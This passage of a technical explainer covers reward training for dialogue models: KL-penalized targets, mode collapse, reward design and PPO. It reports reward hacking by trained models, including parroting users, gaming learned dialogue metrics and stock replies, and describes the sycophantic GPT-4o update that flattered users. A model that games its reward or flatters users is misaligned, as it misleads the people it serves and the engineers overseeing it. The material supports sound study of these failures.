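| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For $\beta=1$, the three unnormalized weights are $0.6$, $0.3e\approx0.82$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.74$, which sum to 2.15. Always asking the question would earn the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of $\log 10\approx2.30$, for a net score of -0.30. The reference model, which has no penalty, scores 0.50, and the target scores 0.77. At this setting, collapsing entirely onto the question is therefore worse than leaving the reference model unchanged.

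Each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.25$. At $\beta=1$ the middle reply is still the most likely, because the reference model gave it three times the probability of the best reply. The best reply becomes the most likely once $\beta$ falls below $1/\log 3$, or about 0.91, so a modest change in $\beta$ can change which reply a fully trained model gives most often.

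Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief given new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what a reply looks like, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the target $p^*$ is the updated belief.

The reading is easiest to follow when $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive. Then $e^R$ is that probability, and the target is the reference model's distribution over replies, conditioned on the reply being inoffensive. If the three replies had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being inoffensive, their probabilities under the target would be about 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01. Reward training searches for the network that comes closest to this distribution, which statisticians call variational inference.

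A bad result can therefore have two causes. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or training may have failed to reach the right target. A program can also sample from such a target without any training. For example, it can ban swear words by discarding every reply that contains one and sampling again, which doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other replies.

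Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term ruins the model, while other methods that minimise a divergence work about as well without being reinforcement learning. The mathematics is the same under either name, so the argument doesn't change what a training run does. By their own account, it also gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$, which engineers have to find by experiment. It also doesn't explain why, in one large set of experiments by other researchers, the average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model.

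### Is the collapse in the target?

Under the Bayesian reading, whether the KL penalty fully prevents collapse depends on $\beta$. Dividing the reward by a $\beta$ of 0.25 has the same effect as counting the same evidence four times, which makes the posterior far too concentrated.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at common settings the target itself has little variety, so even perfect training would end in collapse. Their main tool is the ratio between two replies, from which $Z$ cancels:

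$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.001$, which has been described as a common setting, a reply that scores only 0.1 higher than another becomes about $10^{43}$ times as probable, if the two were equally likely under the reference model. A reward model for chat can easily score two good replies 0.1 apart for no reason a person would recognise, and the target distribution would then give almost no probability to the lower-scoring one.

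If two replies earn the same reward, the last term is zero and they keep their reference ratio whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose both hiking replies earned 1 and "Fine, thanks" earned 0. At $\beta=0.25$, the target probabilities would be about 0.03 for "Fine, thanks", 0.73 for the short hiking reply and 0.24 for the long one, so the ratio between the hiking replies would still be three to one. Lowering $\beta$ further would only push the probability of "Fine, thanks" closer to zero. Reward training with a KL penalty therefore does not favor a good reply that the reference model neglected unless that reply scores higher than the alternatives.

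The target keeps all the variety that the reference model had among its good replies, so "collapse" is a somewhat misleading term for this. Exact ties in reward are also rare in chat, where reward models give finely graded scores. The danger for dialogue is small differences in reward combined with a small $\beta$.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested exact ties by asking a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and giving either answer a reward of 1. Across a range of values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. But under their own formula, the target keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The target therefore explains a complete collapse only if the model hardly ever wrote 2 to begin with, and it doesn't explain any run that ended on 2. The feedback that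 Sinha and colleagues describe, set off by chance in the early samples, fits those runs better. Some of the collapse seems to come from the training process as well as from the target.

To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target gives every good reply the same probability. They choose as an anchor one good reply that has high probability under the reference model. Any other reply that scores above a threshold gets the anchor's reward plus $\beta$ times the anchor's log-probability minus its own, both under the reference model. In the example of the tied hiking replies, the longer one would get an extra $0.25\times\log 3\approx0.27$, and both would end up with a probability of 0.49.

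On open-ended chat prompts, a standard REINFORCE-style method produced no clear collapse in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.88, well within the margin of error, and the variety of word sequences increased. One measure of variety in meaning did fall, from 0.220 to 0.192. With the adjusted rewards, the average number of distinct kinds was 4.14 in one version and 4.62 in another, and a separate reward model also scored the replies higher. One risk is that the adjustment relaxes the KL penalty for high-scoring replies, including odd ones that the reward model overrates.

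Dymetman adds that the policy can also collapse when the network can't represent the target exactly. In his example there are five possible outputs with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. The ideal policy would produce only those three, in their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can represent only two other policies. One nearly keeps those proportions but produces valid outputs 93 percent of the time. The other puts 88 percent of its probability on the third output and produces valid outputs 98 percent of the time. Once $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher, although it has lost most of the variety. Such trade-offs are presumably more common in a small network such as GPT-2 than in a large one.

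### How deep the difference goes

Several researchers have shown that reward training and maximum likelihood are closer than they appear from their gradients. In each case, the connection depends on which outcome the likelihood is computed for.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses "likelihood" to mean the likelihood of people's judgements. It studies training in which people compare two replies and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply $y$ a score $r(y)$. The probability that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A policy then trains on those scores. The alternative is to skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the log-probability of each reply as its score.

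Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under certain conditions. In the simplest version, training maximises the reward plus a bonus for variety, and the best policy has probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Its log-probabilities are the reward scores minus a constant, which cancels when two replies are compared. The policy and the reward model therefore predict human choices equally well, so the reward that best fits the choices also gives the best-fitting policy. The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scores. Because the data are comparisons, it doesn't show that reward training is equivalent to imitating human replies.

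In practice, training with a reward model still worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, to summarise Reddit posts with and without a reward model. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser. In the version with a reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new comparison to learn from. GPT-4o preferred summaries from the model trained this way by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the team used all the comparisons or only a fraction. The result is puzzling because the reward model had learned from the same comparisons and couldn't add any information about what people like.

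The team found that neither extra training steps nor a difference in the penalty explained the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the sampling stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and the second stage then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule.

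If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which shrank the advantage to about one point. The advantage disappeared when they replaced human-like judgements with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with one particular human summary, which no judge can work out without knowing that summary. Both results fit the explanation, though two-word summaries also leave much less room for improvement. The study did not test dialogue. Recognising a dull or rude reply is probably easier than writing a good one, which would favour reward training, but DialoGPT's replies are short enough that the advantage might be modest.

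Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, start from ordinary imitation of human text and find a reward hidden in it. They treat the logit $f(s,a)$ of token $a$ after the text $s$ as an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the model writes $a$ and then continues as well as it can. On that assumption, they prove that maximum likelihood training is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from the behaviour of someone who seeks it. The reward for a single token is the value of choosing it minus the best value available afterwards:

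$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-\max_{a'}f(s+a,\,a')$$

If "soup" has a logit of 5.0 after "Try the", and the highest logit after "Try the soup" is 4.2, then the reward for "soup" is 0.8. Every token gets its own reward, so there is no need to divide one final score among the tokens.

They tested this on dialogue with T5-Base, a language model comparable in size to the small versions of GPT-2. They first trained it on 60,000 message-and-reply pairs from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They then trained it on a million messages from film subtitles, without the recorded replies, using the reward taken from its earlier logits.

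| Training after DailyDialog | BLEU, up to 2 words | BLEU, up to 4 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.96 | 3.69 |
| Imitating the subtitle replies | 8.75 | 3.06 |
| Imitating its own replies | 9.10 | 3.73 |
| Recovered reward, all paid at the end | 9.75 | 3.99 |
| Recovered reward, paid token by token | 11.02 | 4.30 |

Training the model to imitate the real subtitle replies made it worse, probably because the subtitles are noisy and maximum likelihood trains the model to reproduce the noise. Giving the same total reward token by token worked better than giving it all at the end. But training that always used fresh samples from the current policy was unstable and produced meaningless sentences. Hao and colleagues got their results by sampling from a copy of the policy that they updated only every 5,000 steps.

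These gains are weaker evidence of better conversation than they seem. The sum of the token rewards is highest when the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so the optimal policy is greedy decoding of the model that Hao and colleagues started with, including its dullness and repetition. BLEU doesn't detect these flaws, as the DialoGPT test showed. A reward recovered from imitation can make training more efficient, but it contains no new information about which replies people like.

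In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the likelihood is that of success. The method, MaxRL for short, is for tasks in which every answer is right or wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the model gets a problem right, standard reward training maximises $p$, whereas maximum likelihood would maximise $\log p$. The two are related by a series:

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\dots$$

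The first term has the same gradient as $p$, so standard reward training is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The approximation is good for easy problems but poor for hard ones. At $p=0.9$, the first term is -0.1 and the logarithm is -0.105, while at $p=0.01$ they are -0.99 and -4.6.

The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, and this division gives hard problems far more weight. The table compares the weights with those of MaxRL and GRPO, a widely used method that divides advantages by the spread of rewards among replies to the same prompt.

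| Chance of success | Standard reward training | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

MaxRL keeps as many terms of the series as there are samples per problem. It changes REINFORCE only slightly, dividing the summed gradients of the successful samples by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. If one answer in 16 is right, it counts 16 times as much as before. With unlimited samples, the method becomes maximum likelihood training on the model's own correct answers.

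The experiments support the theory. In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible, MaxRL came close to it given enough samples, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting point. On maths problems, models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did at least as well on the first attempt when trained with MaxRL as with GRPO. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO's success over many attempts.

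Little of this carries over directly to chat, where replies are rarely just right or wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and does not extend directly to graded rewards. Outputs must also be clearly valid or invalid to define Dymetman's ideal policy (the reference model restricted to valid outputs) or to measure success rates as Nguyen and colleagues did. However, the two gradients, the formula for the KL-penalised target and the ratio between two replies hold for any reward.

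An engineer could make a chat reward right-or-wrong by setting a threshold, for instance by counting a reply as a success if users would probably like it. Every reply above the threshold would then get the same reward, so training would not favor an excellent reply over one that barely passed.

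## Choosing a reward and finding its weaknesses

Reward training uses the same formulas for any score, so what the model learns depends on the score the engineers choose. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so engineers use a proxy, a score that usually rises as replies get better. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to raise the score in ways that don't improve its replies.

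A proxy reward can score nearly every ordinary reply correctly and still fail in training. Suppose it gives a top score to one bad reply that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test on 1,000 sampled replies would probably miss it. A training run might sample a million replies, so the bad one would come up at least a hundred times, and each time training would make it more probable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target.

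### Formulas and classifiers

The cheapest reward is a formula that a computer can apply to any reply. BLEU is one example, but it undervalues most good replies because a message has many good answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to cure DialoGPT's dullness by turning their backward ranking score into a reward:

$$R=p(\text{message}\mid\text{reply})$$

Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT on this reward with the policy gradient, using the average reward of the samples as a baseline. The reward on held-out conversations rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating whatever the user had just said. Few replies make a message easier to guess than the message itself, so copying it earns close to the highest possible reward. They suspected that transformers, the type of network GPT-2 is, get trapped in such solutions because they are so flexible. Older recurrent networks had not had this problem.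 But the reward itself favors copying, and a weaker network may have been worse at finding that solution.

The formula had done no such harm when it only ranked 16 sampled replies, because choosing the best of 16 can make any particular reply at most 16 times as probable. If DialoGPT repeats the user's message once in 100,000 replies, ranking can raise that to about once in 6,000. Training can raise it to almost every reply, so a score that is safe for ranking samples can be a bad reward.

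A classifier is a trained model that sorts replies into categories, such as suitable and unsuitable. It can learn to spot faults that are hard to express in a formula, but it needs examples of them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Self-learning End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, made their own examples for a booking system. They read 200 conversations between people and bots, identified five common faults, and damaged good replies to imitate them:

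- repeating the bot's previous reply
- swapping in a reply from another conversation
- leaving out part of the requested information
- repeating random words
- swapping in both a wrong record of the user's requirements and a wrong reply.

A small GPT-2 classifier learned to distinguish the damaged replies from good ones, and its output determined whether the bot received a reward of 1 or -1. Training on this reward improved the bot on all four booking tasks tested. But the classifier's examples of bad replies covered only the five faults, not other problems such as rudeness or needless length.

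### Whether the listener understands

A booking system usually chooses a system act, also called a dialogue act, before it words a reply. Good wording lets a listener work out the act from the sentence. *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (Ohashi and Higashinaka, 2022) presents ANTOR, a method that rewards the system when the act can be worked out from its wording.

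They first trained a small GPT-2 by maximum likelihood to turn acts into sentences, using 56,750 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between tourists and a clerk. In reward training, GPT-2 writes a sentence for an act, and a separate language-understanding model, standing in for the user, guesses the act from the sentence. The reward is based on the F1 score, which compares the guessed items with the intended ones:

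$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct}}{2\times\text{correct}+\text{missed}+\text{wrong}}$$

If an act has two items and the listener model gets one right but replaces the other with a wrong item, F1 is $2/(2+1+1)=0.5$. Weighting rare items more heavily keeps greetings from dominating, and a KL penalty keeps GPT-2 near its starting point.

For one dialogue act, GPT-2 had to ask where and when a taxi should pick up the user. Before reward training, it wrote "What time would you like to leave and where are you departing from?", which the listener model interpreted as a question about a train. After training, it wrote "Where would you like to be picked up and at what time?", which the listener model interpreted correctly. The success rate on questions about where a taxi ride should start rose from 14.5 to 90.4 percent.

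Ohashi and Higashinaka also tried two harder conditions. In one, a program swapped or deleted words to imitate speech recognition in a noisy place. In the other, the listener model had learned only from sentences with beginners' vocabulary. These are the F1 scores with BERT, a widely used language-understanding model, as the listener:

| Condition | GPT-2, maximum likelihood | GPT-2, reward training |
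|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| Loudest background noise | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| Beginners' vocabulary | 70.8 | 87.0 |

The gains are large, but little of the improvement comes from clearer words. In the noisy condition, the word error rate fell only from 28.3 to 28.0 percent. With the beginner listener, the share of beginner-level words rose only from 64.8 to 67.0 percent. GPT-2 seems mostly to have learned phrases that this listener model recognises, such as "I recommend" before the name of a restaurant.

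A person who had just asked for a taxi would not have thought the question was about a train. Ohashi and Higashinaka expect the method to adapt differently to people, but they did not test it with people. Their reward also covers only the wording, so a clear recommendation of the wrong restaurant earns the full reward, because the system chose the restaurant before GPT-2 wrote anything.

### The other speaker's next reply

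A reply can also earn its reward through the answer it gets. Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, trained DialoGPT to draw a particular kind of answer from the other speaker. During training, a second chatbot with fixed parameters played that speaker. The reward $R_I$ depended on the second chatbot's answer. It measured the answer's length, its closeness to a target emotion, or the number of words it contained from a list, such as foods. A coherence reward $R_C$, the probability that an ordinary GPT-2 gives to DialoGPT's reply, was meant to keep the conversation sensible:

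$$R=\lambda R_I+(1-\lambda)R_C$$

Su and colleagues used three training partners: another DialoGPT, a small model trained on film dialogue, and a retrieval program that picks its answers from about 100,000 stored sentences. The method worked on these partners. For instance, the film model's average answer grew from 3.7 to 10.1 words. They then had 19 people, mostly students, answer the chatbot's replies and rate each reply's relevance from 1 to 5.

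| Partner in training | Words per answer | Relevance | Food words per answer | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original DialoGPT) | 5.82 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| DialoGPT | 6.05 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 2.63 |
| Film model | 2.74 | 2.31 | 0.05 | 2.42 |
| Retrieval program | 5.90 | 1.52 | 0.21 | 1.47 |
| All three | 7.21 | 2.79 | 0.68 | 1.53 |

The chatbot that nearly tripled the film model's answers cut people's answers in half because it had learned the film model's quirks. Training with all three partners worked better on people, probably because a trick has to work on all three partners to earn a high average reward.

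The chatbot learned an obvious trick for earning the food reward, usually asking "What is your favorite food?" whatever the person had said. People mentioned food more often, but they rated the chatbot's replies about half as relevant as before.

The results for emotion look better. When the target was anxiety, people rated the replies from all four versions as more relevant than the original DialoGPT's. The emotional distance between people's answers and the target fell from 0.41 to 0.27 in the best version but rose slightly in two of the others, so the evidence that the chatbot can make people anxious comes mostly from one version and 19 people.

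This kind of reward measures influence, whether or not the influence is good for the person. Su and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to provoke anger or racist language.

### Human preferences

When no formula captures what people want, engineers can ask people to choose between texts and train a model to predict their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They worked on stories and summaries rather than dialogue, but the method later became standard for chatbots.

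For each passage, paid labellers saw four texts by GPT-2 and picked the best. A second copy of GPT-2, with a new output layer that returns a single number, became the reward model. If it gives the texts scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted probability that a labeller picks text $b$ is

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

If four texts score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top text has a 61 percent chance of being chosen. Training maximizes the probability of the labellers' actual choices, so the reward model itself learns by maximum likelihood. The team first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but even good labellers used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed.

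The easier task was to continue a passage of fiction in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on a classifier's score for how positive a product review is. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time, presumably because a happy passage in a novel has little in common with a positive review.

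Summaries needed far more labels. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles.

| Result for the trained model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers preferred it to a human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
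| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The model beat human writers 96 percent of the time, which was suspiciously high for its size. It had learned to select and copy whole sentences, skipping greetings and other preamble. Even so, it lost to a program that always copies the first three sentences.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. A GPT-2 trained on human summaries wrote more freely but summarised only 8 of 30 posts and 19 of 30 articles accurately. Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers rejected the human summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to the working conditions, since labellers wanted to work fast and could quickly check whether a summary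 contained copied sentences.

When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61 percent of the time and two labellers 46 percent, but a researcher and a labeller only 38 percent. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. The labellers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', though the margins of error are wide. A preference model learns what labellers choose under the conditions of the job, including choices that come from shortcuts.

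Engineers now often replace the labellers with a language model judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested this on DailyDialog with a 3-billion-parameter model. The judge could see the real human reply, and scored the model's reply for similar meaning and for including all the same information. The scores rose throughout training, but in blind comparisons with the real reply, raters never chose a reply from the judge-trained models. They had chosen the original model's reply 36.5 percent of the time, and maximum likelihood training on the same conversations raised this to 47.25 percent. The judge-trained models' replies had become long and full of needless agreement.

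The KL coefficient in that experiment was only 0.001, so the penalty did little to stop the model from optimizing for small differences in score. Imitation also had an advantage because the raters compared each reply with what a person had said. Still, giving the judge the right answer did not prevent reward hacking.

### Training against learned metrics

Researchers have built many models that score dialogue, and they usually check how well the scores correlate with human ratings. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) used six of these metrics as rewards for BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, to see which responses training would favor. They trained with each metric on three sets of conversations, ten times per set, and kept the highest-scoring run.

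In all 18 combinations, BlenderBot ended up with a strategy that nobody would call conversation. In 13 it gave one fixed reply to every message. In three it parroted the conversation so far, and in two it used a template with a gap for words from the conversation. Some of the results, with the scores of human replies for comparison:

| Metric and conversations | What the trained model replied | Score | Human score |
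|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, DailyDialog | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| USR retrieval, DailyDialog | Parts of the conversation so far | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| ATT, DailyDialog | A string of exclamations and asterisks | 0.435 | 0.0006 |
| USR full, DailyDialog | "i'm not sure if i'd like to", then copied words | 7.091 | 7.904 |

The final strategy outscored human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. The question about the car is good English and would be a fine reply to someone who has just bought one, which may be why MAUDE scores it so highly. Someone who read it only once, next to a suitable message, would not notice the problem.

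These metrics had correlated reasonably well with human ratings, but only on replies from people and ordinary chatbots. That correlation is little evidence of how a metric will score the strange replies that training produces.

USR full, which combines two of the other metrics, can be exploited by copying the conversation. Deriu and colleagues found that a plain copy scored 9.429 on DailyDialog, well above the 7.904 for human replies. The metric had seemed more resistant than the others because both templates scored below human replies, and ten training runs had not revealed the copying weakness. Finding no cheating in a training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

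### A test before the real run

Deriu and colleagues designed their method to test metrics, but it works for any reward. An engineer with a new reward for GPT-2 can go through these steps before a long run:

1. Score some cheats by hand, such as a copy of the user's message, a stock question, random words, and a good reply padded to three times its length. If any of them beats a human reply, repair the reward first.
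2. Train a small model briefly, with several random seeds and with the KL penalty weak or switched off, so that problems appear sooner. Deriu and colleagues needed at most 7,500 updates.
3. Read the replies to 50 very different messages side by side. Count repeated openings and sentences, words copied from the message, and length.
4. Have people compare some of the replies with the original model's, without showing them the reward.
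5. Change the reward to deal with what turned up, and start again from the original model, since the trained one has already picked up the bad habit.

Ziegler and colleagues took the second step to its extreme by training GPT-2 against their classifier for positive reviews with no KL penalty. Two sampled continuations of the same romantic passage opened with the same gibberish, including "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Gibberish is easy to spot. A KL penalty makes the replies look more natural, which is good for users but makes cheating harder to see.

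Someone also has to read the output during the real run. A bug in Ziegler's code once reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training rewarded the texts that labellers liked least while keeping the English fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced only that, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

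### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A far larger system later failed in a similar way. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial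 by itself. The company called this an early assessment. It published no experiment with the ratings removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem they caused.

Some of the expert testers who read the model's output for OpenAI before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it in a trial, but later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly after the withdrawal began, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

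The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty when the labellers who trained the summariser also judged it. A test can only expose a bad reward if it measures something other than that reward. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a release if its testers have a bad impression of the model, even when the measured results are good.

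### Repairing the reward

The usual first fix is to add another reward that corrects the fault. In Su and colleagues' experiments, DialoGPT's replies were nearly all alike without the coherence reward, and their perplexity given the user's message exceeded 10,000. With the reward, the perplexity was mostly below 100, but the chatbot still asked everyone about their favourite food.

A weighted sum allows this because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1 and have equal weights. A reply that exploits the influence reward, scoring 1 for influence and 0.1 for coherence, gets 0.55, while an honest reply that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. If the engineer multiplies the two rewards, the first reply gets 0.1 and the honest one gets 0.25. Multiplying doesn't help when a bad reply scores high on both, as a plain copy of the conversation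 did with USR full.

The parts of a reward also need comparable scales. In the formula Su and colleagues print, coherence is the probability of the whole reply. At a perplexity of 50, a ten-token reply has a probability of about $10^{-17}$, which would be negligible next to a reward that counts words. Since removing the coherence reward made such a difference, their program presumably rescales it. Adding a reward to a sum also reduces the influence of those already in it, as the GPT-4o update illustrates.

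Another fix is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest output. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times during each main summary run, with fresh labels each time. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries about 65 percent of the time over those produced with a reward model trained once on the same number of labels. Retraining made no difference for the style tasks. It can correct a reward model's errors in predicting labellers' judgments, but not errors in the judgments themselves. It had no effect on the copying because the people who gave the new labels used the same shortcut.

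Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties while training is under way. They worked with a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks, replying to people in counselling and writing short stories, each with its own preference model. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

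$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A penalty leaves the list when no reply triggers it any more.

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. Nearly all the stories came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One "Okay" does no harm, so a reward model that scores replies one at a time has no reason to mark it down. Benchmarks that used a different language model as judge first rose and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. Counselling scores run from 1 to 6 and story scores from 0 to 100:

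| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the new method. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and their scores showed similar gaps. No people rated the conversations. The largest gain was on a scale where repeated phrases and formulaic structure lower the score, and many of the penalties target these same faults.

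Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would solve the "Okay" problem, since the reward model would then see the model's earlier replies and could notice the repetition. They had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged the rewards. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the model again stacked questions and offered menus of options, as it had in the single-reply runs.

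They also retrained the counselling reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones between clean replies and replies with the known bad habits. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent. Retraining fixed the known weaknesses, but a new policy trained on the model went through the same rise and fall, mostly with new bad habits that exploited other weaknesses.

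Penalties share this weakness, since each one deals with a habit that has already appeared. Under the new method, "Okay" at first spread just as it had without penalties, and it kept spreading until a penalty for it was added. However, a new penalty takes effect within a few steps, and the run doesn't have to restart. The method also needs an extra model to check every reply, and for GPT-2 that model would be far larger than the one in training. But an engineer who reads the output can write many of the same penalties as short programs, such as one that subtracts 0.5 from any reply that copies five words in a row from the user's message.

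Stopping training early takes even less effort. In Baldo's counselling runs, the best version trained on the reward model alone scored 3.69, recovering about three quarters of the gap between the final scores of 3.37 and 3.80. But the engineer needs a measure of quality separate from the reward to know when to stop.

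## Training GPT-2 on its own sampled replies

Once engineers have a reward, they train GPT-2 in a loop. The model writes replies, a program scores them, and a small update to the model makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. The training is on-policy, meaning that each update uses only replies the current policy has just sampled. The usual algorithm for GPT-2 is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues used it in their 2019 experiments with human preferences, and Ramamurthy and colleagues included it in their library in 2022.

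### The loop

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on recorded dialogues by maximum likelihood.
2. Freeze a copy of the result as the reference model.
3. Add a value head, which predicts the return from the text so far.
4. Take a batch of dialogue histories and sample a reply to each from the policy.
5. Score every finished reply with the reward.
6. For each token, subtract a KL penalty that depends on how far the policy's probability has moved from the reference model's.
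7. Estimate the advantage of each token.
8. Adjust the policy and the value head in several passes over the batch, using PPO's clipped objective.
9. Discard the batch and go back to step 4.

The value head can share the policy's network or have its own. Ramamurthy and colleagues gave it a second copy of the language model with a new, randomly initialized output layer. This takes more memory, but training the value head to predict returns then can't change the layers that generate the replies.

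### One update in numbers

Suppose GPT-2 answers the question about what to order with "Try the soup" and the end-of-text token, and the whole reply receives a score of 1.0. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2. For each token, the program subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. The token's reward is $-\beta$ times this log-ratio, and the last token also receives the reply's score.

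| Token | Log-ratio | Token reward | Predicted return before it | Prediction error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.1 | -0.02 | 0.50 | -0.02 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.4 | -0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| soup | -0.1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | -0.18 | 0.28 |
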